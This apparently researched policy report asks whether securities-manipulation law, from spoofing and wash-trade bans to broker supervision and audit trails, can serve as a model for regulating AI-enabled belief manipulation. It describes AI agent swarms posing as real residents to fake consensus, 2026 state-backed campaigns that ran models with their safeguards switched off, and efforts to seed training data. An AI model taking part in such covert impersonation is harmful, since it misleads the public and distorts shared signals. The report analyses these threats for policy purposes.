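# Can securities manipulation law serve as a template for AI-enabled belief manipulation?

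## How prices and online popularity can be faked

Market manipulation means deliberately giving a market false signals about supply, demand or price. The United States outlawed it in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and most other countries with financial markets have since done the same. Regulators have had some ninety years to work out what counts as manipulation, how to prove it and which firms should watch for it. Social media now has a similar problem, but the law there is far less settled. One operator can run thousands of accounts, with AI models writing every post, to make a fringe claim look popular or a minority opinion look widely shared. AI-enabled belief manipulation is the covert, coordinated use of AI to distort what many people believe, or what they believe others think. There are broadly three views on whether securities law can guide a response. Some people would create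 a similar offence, some would copy the continuing duties that regulators place on exchanges and brokers, and some think the two problems are too different for the comparison to help much.

### Shared signals

People can buy a share if they think it is worth more than its current price, or sell it if they think it is worth less. They act on different information, so one may have read the accounts closely while another supplies the company and is still waiting to be paid. Nobody sees all of these reasons, but each trade nudges the price, so it gives even someone who knows nothing about the company a rough summary of what everyone else knows. Lenders use the price to value collateral, and pension funds use it to value their holdings. Other traders use it too, and they also watch the queue of people waiting to buy or sell, because a long queue of buyers suggests that some of them have good news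 about the company.

Manipulators exploit that inference. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, calls the result an artificial price, meaning one that a manipulation has pushed above or below the level that supply and demand would have produced.

A price is one kind of shared signal, meaning a public summary of many people's actions that others rely on. Online examples include review scores, which summarize the ratings of several hundred diners, and trending lists, which show the topics that unusually many people are posting about. Apparent consensus is also a shared signal, though it has no number attached. Someone who scrolls through forty replies and finds thirty-five on one side forms an estimate of what people think. Chatbot answers are a more recent example. A chatbot composes its answer from text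 that many people wrote, some of it in the training data and some on pages it looks up at the time, and a user can easily take the answer for a summary of what the world knows.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that citizens revise their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. They add that all such signals depend on independence, since a crowd's pooled judgment can beat that of experts only if its members judge independently. A thousand five-star reviews from one person amount to one review, but a reader who cannot tell that one person wrote them will count that opinion a thousand times.

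### The same trick on an exchange and on a social network

Suppose a small company's shares trade on an exchange that publishes an order book, a list of the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell that no one has yet accepted. The book shows bids for 200 shares at $10.00 and offers to sell 200 shares at $10.05. A trader owns 1,000 shares and wants more than $10.00 each for them. She bids for 5,000 shares at $9.99 without intending to buy any. The book now shows bids for 5,200 shares and offers to sell 200. Her bids are one cent lower than the genuine ones, so sellers would have to fill the genuine bids for 200 shares before reaching hers.

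Other traders, many of them computer programs that read the order book continuously, take the excess of buy orders as a sign of good news about the company. They buy the 200 shares on offer and raise their own bids to, say, $10.10. The trader sells them her 1,000 shares at that price and cancels the 5,000 she had bid for. Nothing has changed at the company, so the price drifts back to $10.00. By selling at $10.10 instead of $10.00, she has gained $100 at her buyers' expense.

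Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone fills them, so that others misread demand. In 2015, the enforcement director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the harm as false information about trading interest entering the market (quoted in Dolgopolov, 2021). New Zealand's regulator, the FMA (2020), says people should place orders only when they intend to buy or sell.

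Suppose a rumour spreads on a social network that a town's tap water is unsafe. Today 200 people have posted about it, 100 of them worried and 100 scoffing. The network lists a topic as trending once it passes 3,000 posts in a day. An operator uses AI agents, which are AI models that can operate software and carry out a task without step-by-step instructions, to run 5,000 accounts. Each account posts one worried message in its own style, which raises the count to 5,200 and makes the topic trend. Anyone who opens it finds 5,100 worried posts and 100 scoffing ones, so an evenly split argument looks 98 per cent worried. Residents who had never heard the rumour start asking about it, and a local reporter rings the water company. The next day 4,000 real people post, which keeps the topic on the list even if the operator switches off every agent.

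In each case 5,000 of the 5,200 items that observers counted were sham, and the harm came from honest people responding sensibly to the count. Each case also depended on there being little genuine activity. Nobody would notice 5,000 extra bids in an order book that already held two million, or 5,000 extra posts around a World Cup final. The SEC's investor glossary entry *Market manipulation* warns that microcap stocks, the shares of very small companies, are more susceptible to manipulation.

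The two stories differ in three ways that matter later in this report. If a large seller had appeared before the trader cancelled her orders, she would have had to buy 5,000 unwanted shares for nearly $50,000, whereas the operator risked only the accounts. The trader also had to sell in order to gain, which left a record of a profitable sale just before a mass cancellation. The operator's gain, perhaps the mayor's election defeat or a frightened town, lies off the platform and may never take the form of money. Finally, the share had a price of $10.00 to fall back to, but the rumour had no such level, which makes any legal test harder to write.

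### The main kinds of market manipulation, and who polices them

Spoofing is one of several techniques. In a wash trade, a person trades with himself or an accomplice. Nothing really changes hands, but the market receives false price and volume signals, according to Futures Fundamentals' *Preventing Market Abuse*. In a pump and dump, promoters buy shares in an obscure company, spread exaggerated claims about it, and sell to the people who believed them. Open-market manipulation means moving a price through real trades, without false statements or sham orders, often because the trader holds another contract that pays more at the new price. Benchmark manipulation targets a published reference rate that other contracts depend on, as when bank traders skewed the figures behind Libor, an interest rate that once determined payments on loans around the world.

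In the United States, the SEC polices the markets in shares and other securities, and the CFTC polices those in futures and other derivatives. Both bring civil cases. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes and must meet a higher standard of proof. Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019) notes that prosecutors must prove a case beyond reasonable doubt, while the CFTC must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. In the European Union, national regulators enforce a common Market Abuse Regulation, and the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority enforces a version that the country kept after leaving the EU.

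Exchanges do much of the daily monitoring of their own markets. A typical market surveillance system handles up to 500 million messages a day, according to Futures Fundamentals. In its guidance on spoofing, the CFTC (2013) agreed with the industry that exchanges play an important part in preventing it. On social media, the companies whose services the operators abuse do most of the equivalent monitoring, and much of what the public knows about recent operations comes from them.

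### From fake accounts to AI swarms

Faking popularity is older than AI. For years, platforms have removed what they call coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Older networks relied on repetition. Staff scheduled posts by hand and used rigid scripts, and investigators could identify the accounts by how similarly they behaved.

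Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. It maintains persistent identities and memory. It coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content. It adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and human replies. It operates with minimal human oversight and can deploy across platforms.

In the tap-water example, a crude network would post the same warning 5,000 times. In a swarm, one account might have spent half a year talking about the local football club before mentioning the water. Another would argue patiently with a sceptic and remember the argument a week later. If messages about children drew replies and messages about chlorine did not, all the accounts could switch to children within the hour. They could also like each other's posts, and real users' posts on the same side. Schroeder and colleagues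 also describe a slower method, in which operators fill the web with fabricated chatter so that future chatbots absorb it in training. They suspect that this is already the purpose of the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin set of websites that duplicates articles across hundreds of domains and attracts few human readers.

The definition describes a capability, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms and governments behave. Events later in 2026 showed how much of that capability operators had used.

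### What investigators found in 2026

In September the *New York Times* described campaigns that came close to meeting the definition. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely available Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated the messaging. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, though they called the campaigns crude.

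The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), nearly 80,000 people followed them during the first half of the year. That is a sizeable audience if the followers were real people, but fake accounts can also inflate follower counts. Less is public about the Chinese campaign, which *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) describes only as an experiment with the same approach.

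One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Ahead of Israel's elections, it ran agents on the Chinese model DeepSeek that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports co-founder Maor Sellek's account that the company bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, that their comments had little success, and that the operation was defensive research into how people could misuse such models. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Meta removed most of the accounts linked to the operation. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with research, but also with a firm rehearsing a service for sale, and Israeli voters would have seen the same posts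 in either case.

In August X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew the attention, according to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, insists that evidence of the effort behind these operations is not evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

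The operations that travelled furthest did not depend on volume. On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two of them. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, with a fictitious head named Mia Clark. Its local staff did real research and apparently did not know whom they worked for. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* reports that, during protests in Bolivia, the operators also released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government denied this.

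The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium outlets. It also produced batches of social media comments. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian one 4 on its six-point impact scale, where most campaigns score 1 or 2. It said both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Both operations borrowed the credibility of newspapers and research institutes instead of using swarms, so they are closer to the planted rumour of a pump and dump than to spoofing.

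Twelve days later, a fabrication reached another shared signal, the answers AI tools give. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers tied it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. Jessica Brandt writes in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations) that more than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it.

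Brandt attributes this to a data void, which occurs when there is no authoritative information yet about a new claim. Almost nothing else had been written on the question, so one fabrication made up most of what the chatbots could find, much as a single order can move the price when the order book is thin. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 was not necessarily targeting the chatbots and may simply have benefited from them.

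### Why one chatbot persuading one user is a different problem

Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, so there is reason to worry that a chatbot could talk its user into something false. But that chatbot is only one speaker, and it hasn't faked a crowd or corrupted a source that others consult. Finance has the same distinction. The CFTC's glossary describes the boiler room, a cheap office from which salespeople press unsophisticated investors over the telephone, often with false information. Its victims can lose everything while the exchange price stays undistorted for everyone else, whereas a spoofer distorts that price even for people the spoofer never speaks to.

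The Texas answers fall on the shared side of that line because the same false claim reached everyone who asked. The campaigns of fake accounts do too. They count as covert influence operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Some cases fall on both sides. If 5,000 agents each befriend one resident by private message, posing as neighbours worried about the water, each conversation is one-to-one persuasion, but together they fake a consensus. Such a scheme is comparable to market manipulation because the coordination is hidden.

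## The case for an offence modelled on market manipulation

Renée DiResta worked as a trader at Jane Street before studying online propaganda, and she compared the two fields in a 2017 essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, *There are bots. Look around*. She argued that finance had gone through automation first. Computers that place and cancel orders at great speed had made markets more efficient, but they had also given a few cheats new ways to mislead everyone else. She thought social networks had now reached the same stage.

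Her example is quote stuffing, in which a program floods the market for one share with thousands of orders and cancellations, faster than the market's systems can handle, to slow and confuse other traders. She wrote that someone who sends bots into a hashtag does the same to a conversation.

Quote stuffing jams a market, but a fake crowd is more like layering, another abuse DiResta describes. Layering is spoofing at several prices at once, which makes the order book look fuller than it is. She says that bots and sockpuppets (accounts run under invented identities) can likewise create "the illusion of a mass groundswell". Anyone drafting an offence would need to distinguish jamming a conversation from faking a crowd. Bots that bury a hashtag under gibberish stop people from reading one another, but they don't mislead anyone about what the public thinks. The tap-water example is a much closer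 parallel with market manipulation, because people can read every post and still come away believing that 98 per cent of the town is worried.

DiResta complained that social media, unlike finance, had no one to police it. "It's no one's job to regulate this," she wrote. She pointed out that federal regulation of the securities markets had little support before the crash of 1929, and that the SEC followed in 1934. She proposed an industry-funded regulator, which belongs with the case for copying supervision, but the problem she identified can also support creating an offence.

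### The argument from false signals

People have to rely on shared signals because nobody can ask a whole town what it thinks, so anyone who fakes a signal harms everybody who relies on it. Ordinary fraud law handles this badly because it focuses on a liar, a victim who believed the lie, and a loss. A resident who buys bottled water for a week has lost a few dollars and probably could not name the post that caused it. Fake crowds also do slower harm, because people who know that crowds can be fake start to discount real ones, and a town with a real leak may ignore 3,000 honest complaints. DiResta expected an arms race in which every company, party and activist group would feel compelled to use the same methods. Each faker gains a little and everybody bears the loss, which is a common reason to make something a public offence instead of leaving the victims to sue.

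On this view the wrong lies in the faked signal, so no official has to rule on whether an opinion is true. This matters most to people who worry about censorship. Even if the water is unsafe, the operator has still made one person look like 5,000 worried residents. In the same way, the trader's bids would have been a sham even if the shares had been worth $10.10. A court would have to decide who controlled the accounts and whether the operator meant readers to take them for separate people, but not whether the water was safe. A person posting under one account would still be free to make mistaken claims.

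Finally, financial law shows that legislators can write such a rule. The Securities Exchange Act forbids wash trades made to create "a false or misleading appearance of active trading". In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, so a court can identify one without knowing what the share is worth. Congress's 2010 ban on spoofing in futures markets is just as short, and it depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order before it was filled. Both provisions compare what someone did with what it looked like, which seems possible for online accounts as well as for orders.

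Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that nobody has given a consistent rationale for allowing some trading practices and banning others, and that US law requires intent while UK law does not. A drafter who borrows from finance therefore still has to decide whether to require intent. Supporters of an offence can reply that the plain cases have been illegal for some ninety years while lawyers have argued about the hard ones.

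The obvious hard case online is an organiser who persuades 5,000 real residents to post the same message on the same morning. The residents mean what they post, but the organiser arranged the timing. A US regulator has already had to decide where to draw the line in a similar case.

### The US rule on fake reviews and followers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has probably come closest to banning fake popularity. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since 21 October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. It also prohibits them from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were fake in this way.

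Section 465.8 also forbids anyone to sell, distribute, buy or procure "fake indicators of social media influence". Indicators are metrics the public uses to judge influence, such as followers, views, likes, shares and comments. They are fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts with no real individual behind them, or if they otherwise do not reflect what a real person or organisation did or thought.

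The FTC arrived at that definition by answering objections. One trade association asked whether an influencer who recommends another account would be procuring fake followers. The FTC said no, since real people would be choosing to follow. The same reasoning would protect the organiser of 5,000 real residents. Retailers objected that a firm could break the rule innocently. The FTC accepted that someone might pay for a promotional campaign and unknowingly receive fake followers, so the final text covers only indicators that the seller or buyer knew or should have known were fake. That is easier to prove than the scienter required for US securities fraud, which is intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.

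The FTC has to show that the fake indicators materially misrepresented the buyer's influence or importance or, in a case against a seller, that customers could use them to do so. It does not have to show that anyone bought anything because of the fakes. The FTC wanted a formal rule partly because a rule allows courts to impose civil penalties. Losses from fake reviews are hard to quantify, so without penalties a wrongdoer might pay nothing.

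The rule covers only misrepresentation that serves a commercial purpose, and the FTC acknowledged that people who buy fake followers for other reasons fall outside it. The agency could not simply drop this limit, because its rulemaking power covers practices "in or affecting commerce". Creating a bot does not in itself breach the rule, and neither does paying real people for their likes. The fakes must also inflate the influence of whoever uses them, so bots that push a topic onto a trending list without making any particular account look important do not seem to be covered.

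Sellers of fake followers have fewer ways to avoid the rule. Amazon and an advertising association asked the FTC to cover only indicators that customers actually use to misrepresent themselves, not all those that customers could use that way. The FTC refused, reasoning that selling fake followers is itself commerce and that it would be unreasonable to suppose that no buyer had a commercial purpose. A seller therefore gains little by pointing out that some customers are politicians. But an operator whose AI agents open the accounts and write the posts does not need to buy from a seller.

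US law could reach a small AI-run crowd of fake accounts in a 2026 case, the FTC's *In the Matter of Vanilla Chip LLC*. The agency accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of acquiring about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles in 2023. A contractor ran them with software and generated the comments with ChatGPT. One of the company's founders told the contractor to use different internet addresses so that Facebook would not notice, and later complained that the platforms had suspended almost 50 bots and that users could tell they were not people. The contractor replied that users flagged only 15 of every 100 comments.

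The complaint challenges these bots under the FTC Act's general ban on deceptive practices rather than section 465.8, probably because the conduct it describes came before the rule. Its charges under the rule concern fake and incentivised reviews. The FTC announced that the final order requires the company and its founders to pay $750,000. Two other cases under the rule did not address fake followers either, so section 465.8 may well still be untested. The case against Growth Cave involved testimonials by people who did not disclose that they worked for the company, according to DLA Piper (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the other case, which involved fake five-star reviews for a sham home repair firm.

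### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California has had a bot law that covers elections as well as commerce. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in the state if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot being artificial, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, and aims to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. The state does not have to prove that the deception worked. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, and the law places no duty on platforms.

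The second condition is awkward for the argument from false signals. If the water really is unsafe, the operator can say that the bots deceived people only about who was sending the messages, not about their content. A prosecutor might answer that "I live here and I'm worried" is content too, but the wording leaves room for the dispute that the argument was meant to avoid. The third condition excludes rumours unrelated to a sale or a vote. The definition of a bot also covers only automated accounts for which a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the posts, so an operator might avoid it by having an employee glance at each AI-written post and press a button.

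In 2025 the state came fairly close to removing most of these limits. The California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025) would have required a bot to identify itself in its first message to anyone, answer truthfully when asked, and never try to mislead people about being a bot. The user's purpose would no longer have mattered. The definition of a bot would have covered any account that a reasonable person could mistake for a human and whose posts were substantially the output of generative AI. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 for each violation. Microsoft supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June 2025, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it that August. The committee's analysis had warned of unknown but potentially significant costs to the courts.

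That October, Governor Gavin Newsom did sign a law requiring chatbots capable of relationships with users to disclose that they are not human (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom*, 2025). The law therefore deals with one-to-one conversations.

Even AB 410 would have only partly addressed fake crowds. A label shows that an account is a bot, but not that one person runs it and 4,999 others. Readers who see 5,000 labels would presumably discount the posts, but the posts would still push a topic up a trending list unless the platform excluded them from the count. Nor would the label apply if the operator hired 50 people to run 100 accounts each. In market manipulation law the offence lies in the coordination, so a wash trade is as illegal when two people place the orders by telephone as when software places them.

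### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some AI manipulation. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting how a person or group behaves, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

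Because an effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that anyone meant to manipulate. The European Commission takes this view in its guidelines, published the same month, and accepts that a system may be covered even if it picked up manipulative behaviour its makers never intended. The guidelines do not bind the courts. They exclude lawful persuasion, meaning influence that is open and respects people's freedom to decide.

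Five thousand agents posing as worried residents look like a deceptive technique used on a group, but it is harder to show that they caused a harmful decision. A resident who now thinks the neighbours are worried has changed an opinion, and may not have made any decision. If the resident does buy bottled water, the harm is a few euros. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mention harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests in particular, but do not settle whether a distorted vote would count. The Act treats AI intended to influence elections or voting separately, as a high-risk use that must meet certain safeguards. It also exempts individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way.

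Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, raises a similar problem with therapy chatbots. He accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but he doubts that it will prevent the harm done by a long series of conversations that each seem insignificant. The same doubt applies to a fake crowd, whose posts are individually trivial. Krook also gives trading a stock at an artificially inflated price as an example of manipulation in law. Securities law protects the price itself, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act protects the person who makes a decision, so a regulator has to find such people and show that they were harmed or were likely to be.

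### Foreign interference in EU policy and UK law

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. Those responsible may be states or others, including their proxies inside the target country. Because the definition depends on behaviour and potential harm, an analyst can apply it to accurate posts as well as false ones, without showing that anyone believed them.

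The definition is a working one for analysts and diplomats, however, and creates no offence. It describes the behaviour as "mostly non-illegal". Under a sanctions regime it set up in October 2024, the EU can freeze the assets of people it links to such operations by Russia. The definition does not cover a comparable operation run entirely from within a member state with no foreign involvement.

Section 13 of the UK's National Security Act 2023, in force since December 2023, makes foreign interference a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The conduct it covers includes coercion, acts that are already crimes, and misrepresentation, which means a representation that a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a material way. This includes misrepresenting one's identity or purpose and presenting true information in a misleading way. The offence is therefore very close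 to the argument from false signals. An operator who passes off 5,000 agents as British residents has misrepresented their identity whether or not the water is safe.

The prosecution must also show that the defendant intended an "interference effect", such as interfering with how people take part in politics or make political decisions, or was reckless about causing one. The effect need not occur, so a campaign that nobody noticed could still be a crime. Finally, there must be a link to a foreign power. Either the defendant acts on its behalf, and knows or ought to know this, or the defendant intends to benefit it. The Iranian accounts that posed as ordinary Americans would have been an obvious target for this offence had they posed as Britons. Early charges under the section, in May 2024, instead concerned a forced entry into a home.

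### Fake crowds that fall between the laws

These measures, except possibly California's, can apply to someone who spreads a true message through fake people. Only the AI Act requires proof that anybody acted differently as a result. To that extent, lawmakers have already accepted much of the argument from false signals. But each measure also requires something more, whether a commercial purpose, a sale or a vote, significant harm, or the involvement of a foreign power.

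The tap-water operator's legal position depends heavily on that extra condition. If a foreign intelligence service runs the 5,000 accounts and the town is in Britain, the operator has probably committed a serious crime. If a bottled-water company runs them in the United States, the FTC can treat the posts as a deceptive commercial practice. If the mayor's opponent runs them in California just before polling day, the bot law may apply, subject to the argument over content.

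Suppose instead that the operator is a local resident with a grudge against the water company, using a free model on a home computer. No foreign power, sale or election is involved, and the EU's exemption for personal use would probably apply. The trending list and the replies look exactly the same as in the other three cases. A domestic campaign group that wanted to make its cause look popular would be in much the same position in Britain and the United States, provided it stayed away from elections in California. In the EU it might count as a professional user, and its position would then depend on whether anyone was likely to suffer significant harm.

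This gap probably mattered less when creating a convincing crowd took paid staff. Governments and businesses were the most likely to have them, and the extra conditions covered many of those groups. TruHeight had to hire a contractor in 2023 and still lost more than a quarter of its bots in a week. By 2026 IntelEye could run agents on about 1,000 working accounts, on both sides of an election in its own country. If a British company did the same in Britain without foreign backing, section 13 would not apply. In California, a prosecutor would have to explain which way posts on both sides were meant to influence the vote.

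An offence that covered the resident with the grudge would have to rest on the faked signal alone, as the ban on wash trades does. It would also need to protect people who post under a pseudonym, satirists with an obviously invented persona, and campaigners who mobilise real supporters. The FTC's test, whether a real person's activity or opinion lies behind the number, deals fairly well with the pseudonymous posters and the campaigners. Whether American courts would accept that test for politics instead of supplements depends on free speech law.

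## The case for copying financial supervision instead of the offence

Anyone enforcing an offence has to find the person responsible, and the resident with the grudge may be one anonymous user among millions. The social network is much easier to find. All 5,000 posts pass through it, and its software counts them and puts the topic on the trending list. Some people therefore think the most useful thing to borrow from finance is supervision, which gives firms continuing duties to monitor, report and reduce risk. A spoofer's broker and exchange have these duties whether or not anyone charges the spoofer.

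### Bennett's argument for regulating risk

Owen Bennett (2021), in *The promise of financial services regulatory theory to address disinformation*, argues that European law on disinformation had the wrong target. He defines disinformation as false information created deliberately to harm a person, a group or a country. Much of it is legal, and the harm depends on who sees it and when. To adapt one of his examples, a claim that drinking bleach cures COVID-19 may be a joke among friends but a serious danger just after an influential politician endorses it. A regulator cannot tell the two apart by reading the post. If a law orders platforms to remove harmful posts within 24 hours, they will tend to remove satire and honest mistakes as well.

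Laws of that kind also ignored recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. Platforms make their money from advertising, so they design this software to keep people on the site, and shocking or misleading posts do that well. Bennett cites internal Facebook research from 2016, which found that 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools.

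European financial regulators already assume that a firm's interests differ from the public's. Money laundering law, for instance, requires banks to take precautions in proportion to the risk, because no bank can keep out every criminal. Bennett would treat recommender systems in the same way. A platform would have to assess how its software might spread disinformation and take steps to address that risk, but it would not break the law merely by hosting the material.

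Bennett would write the rules as general principles, as British regulators do when they tell financial firms to run their affairs responsibly and effectively. One of his example principles would require platforms to take effective and proportionate measures to stop disinformation from going viral. One platform might send fast-spreading posts for quick review, while another might change its recommender. Each firm would choose and document its own measures, and a regulator would check the results. Bennett thinks such principles are harder to evade than detailed rules, and that firms take measures they devise themselves more seriously.

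In the tap-water example, a regulator would ask whether the network had considered what happens when one person supplies most of the posts on a topic. The network might decide to count a post from a new account as a tenth of a post. The 5,000 fake accounts would then add 500 to the genuine 200, leaving the topic well short of the 3,000 it needs to trend. The network could do this without removing any posts or forming a view about the water. An operator who had prepared the accounts for six months would get round this, so the network would have to keep revising its methods, which is a reason to prefer a continuing duty to a fixed rule.

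Bennett wrote about false content, but his approach probably suits fake crowds better, because a social network can check whether accounts are independent without judging what they post.

### Where Bennett thinks it could go wrong

Bennett discusses objections at length. Showing a post to fewer people also interferes with free expression, and changing a recommender might, for example, sharply reduce the reach of Black Lives Matter activists. Firms might also comply as cheaply as they can, by expanding the teams that remove posts and leaving the profitable software alone. They would then remove more posts with less oversight, which is what he set out to avoid.

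He also doubts that risk is always the right way to think about the problem. A risk assessor normally asks how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, but nobody has a good way to quantify either for damage to democratic debate. Somebody must also choose which risks to assess, and in practice that would be technology company staff, who may overlook dangers to people unlike themselves.

A firm only has to convince the regulator that it has met the regulator's aims, and critics of financial supervision say that firms put their effort into this rather than into meeting the aims. Bennett adds that a government that wants to suppress dissent could misuse a regulator of speech, and he would not introduce the system in a country where the state routinely ignores the law.

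The 2008 financial crisis is an awkward precedent, because British regulators in particular had relied on broad principles and on the banks' own risk management. Bennett responds in a footnote that some regulators did relatively well, and that these had transparency, expertise and political support. This is a fair answer, but a new regulator of social networks would be unlikely to start with all three.

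### Checks on customers and their orders

Bennett borrows mainly from the rules on bank soundness and money laundering. Regulators looking for market manipulation also use more specific checks, and the trader with 1,000 shares would face them one after another.

US brokers must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. A trader could not open 5,000 accounts in invented names without repeatedly committing identity fraud. Most social networks ask for little more than an email address or a telephone number, and IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts.

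Her orders then pass through the broker's controls. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange to have systems that block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. Their surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

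The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC fined it $12 million. Nobody at Knight had meant to mislead anyone, but the SEC only had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Much of the appeal of supervision is that it doesn't require proof of intent, which can be hard to establish when software acts. Such checks wouldn't necessarily stop a spoofer, though, because each of her bids looks ordinary and she may well have the money to pay for it.

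Social networks similarly limit how quickly an account can post, but they admit the public directly, without a broker who stands between traders and the exchange and is responsible for the orders they send. Networks also have a reason to be lenient because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Companies that supply AI models can act somewhat like brokers, as OpenAI does when it removes operators who misuse its products. But no supplier could cut off the Iranian and Chinese agents, because they ran on freely available models.

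### Reporting suspicions

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, exchanges and the firms that arrange or carry out trades must look for signs of manipulation and report them to the national regulator without delay. The duty covers attempted manipulation, including orders that the customer changed or cancelled. The trader's broker should therefore report her cancelled bids for 5,000 shares even if they misled nobody, and it must not tell her about the report. One report may mean little, but a regulator can combine several about the same person.

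The closest online duty is narrow. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and a crowd of fake residents would not normally qualify. Otherwise companies mostly decide what to disclose. OpenAI published its account of the Russian and Iranian false fronts, but nobody outside a company can tell what it has found and not disclosed.

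Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a way to correct mistakes. In financial supervision, reports of suspicious activity stay confidential so that the regulator can investigate and innocent customers are not embarrassed. The difference is justified because a rumour may outlast the accounts that spread it, so readers need to learn quickly that the crowd spreading it was fake.

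### The audit trail

A regulator that suspects spoofing needs to see orders that never became trades. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), US regulators long relied on questionnaires known as "blue sheets". Their electronic successor, still in use, lists only completed trades, so it would not show a spoofer's sham bids.

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a better system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which they finished in 2024. Exchanges and brokers report when an order arrives, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it. A subsidiary of FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, links these reports into a single history of the order. The system also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers and exchanges. Suppose the trader had placed half of her sham bids through one broker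 and half through another, and sold her shares through a third. The first two brokers would have seen some cancelled orders, and the third would have seen an ordinary sale. The audit trail would show that one customer did all of it, though it would help less if she had used a friend's account.

All this is expensive. The system recorded 154 trillion events in 2024. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

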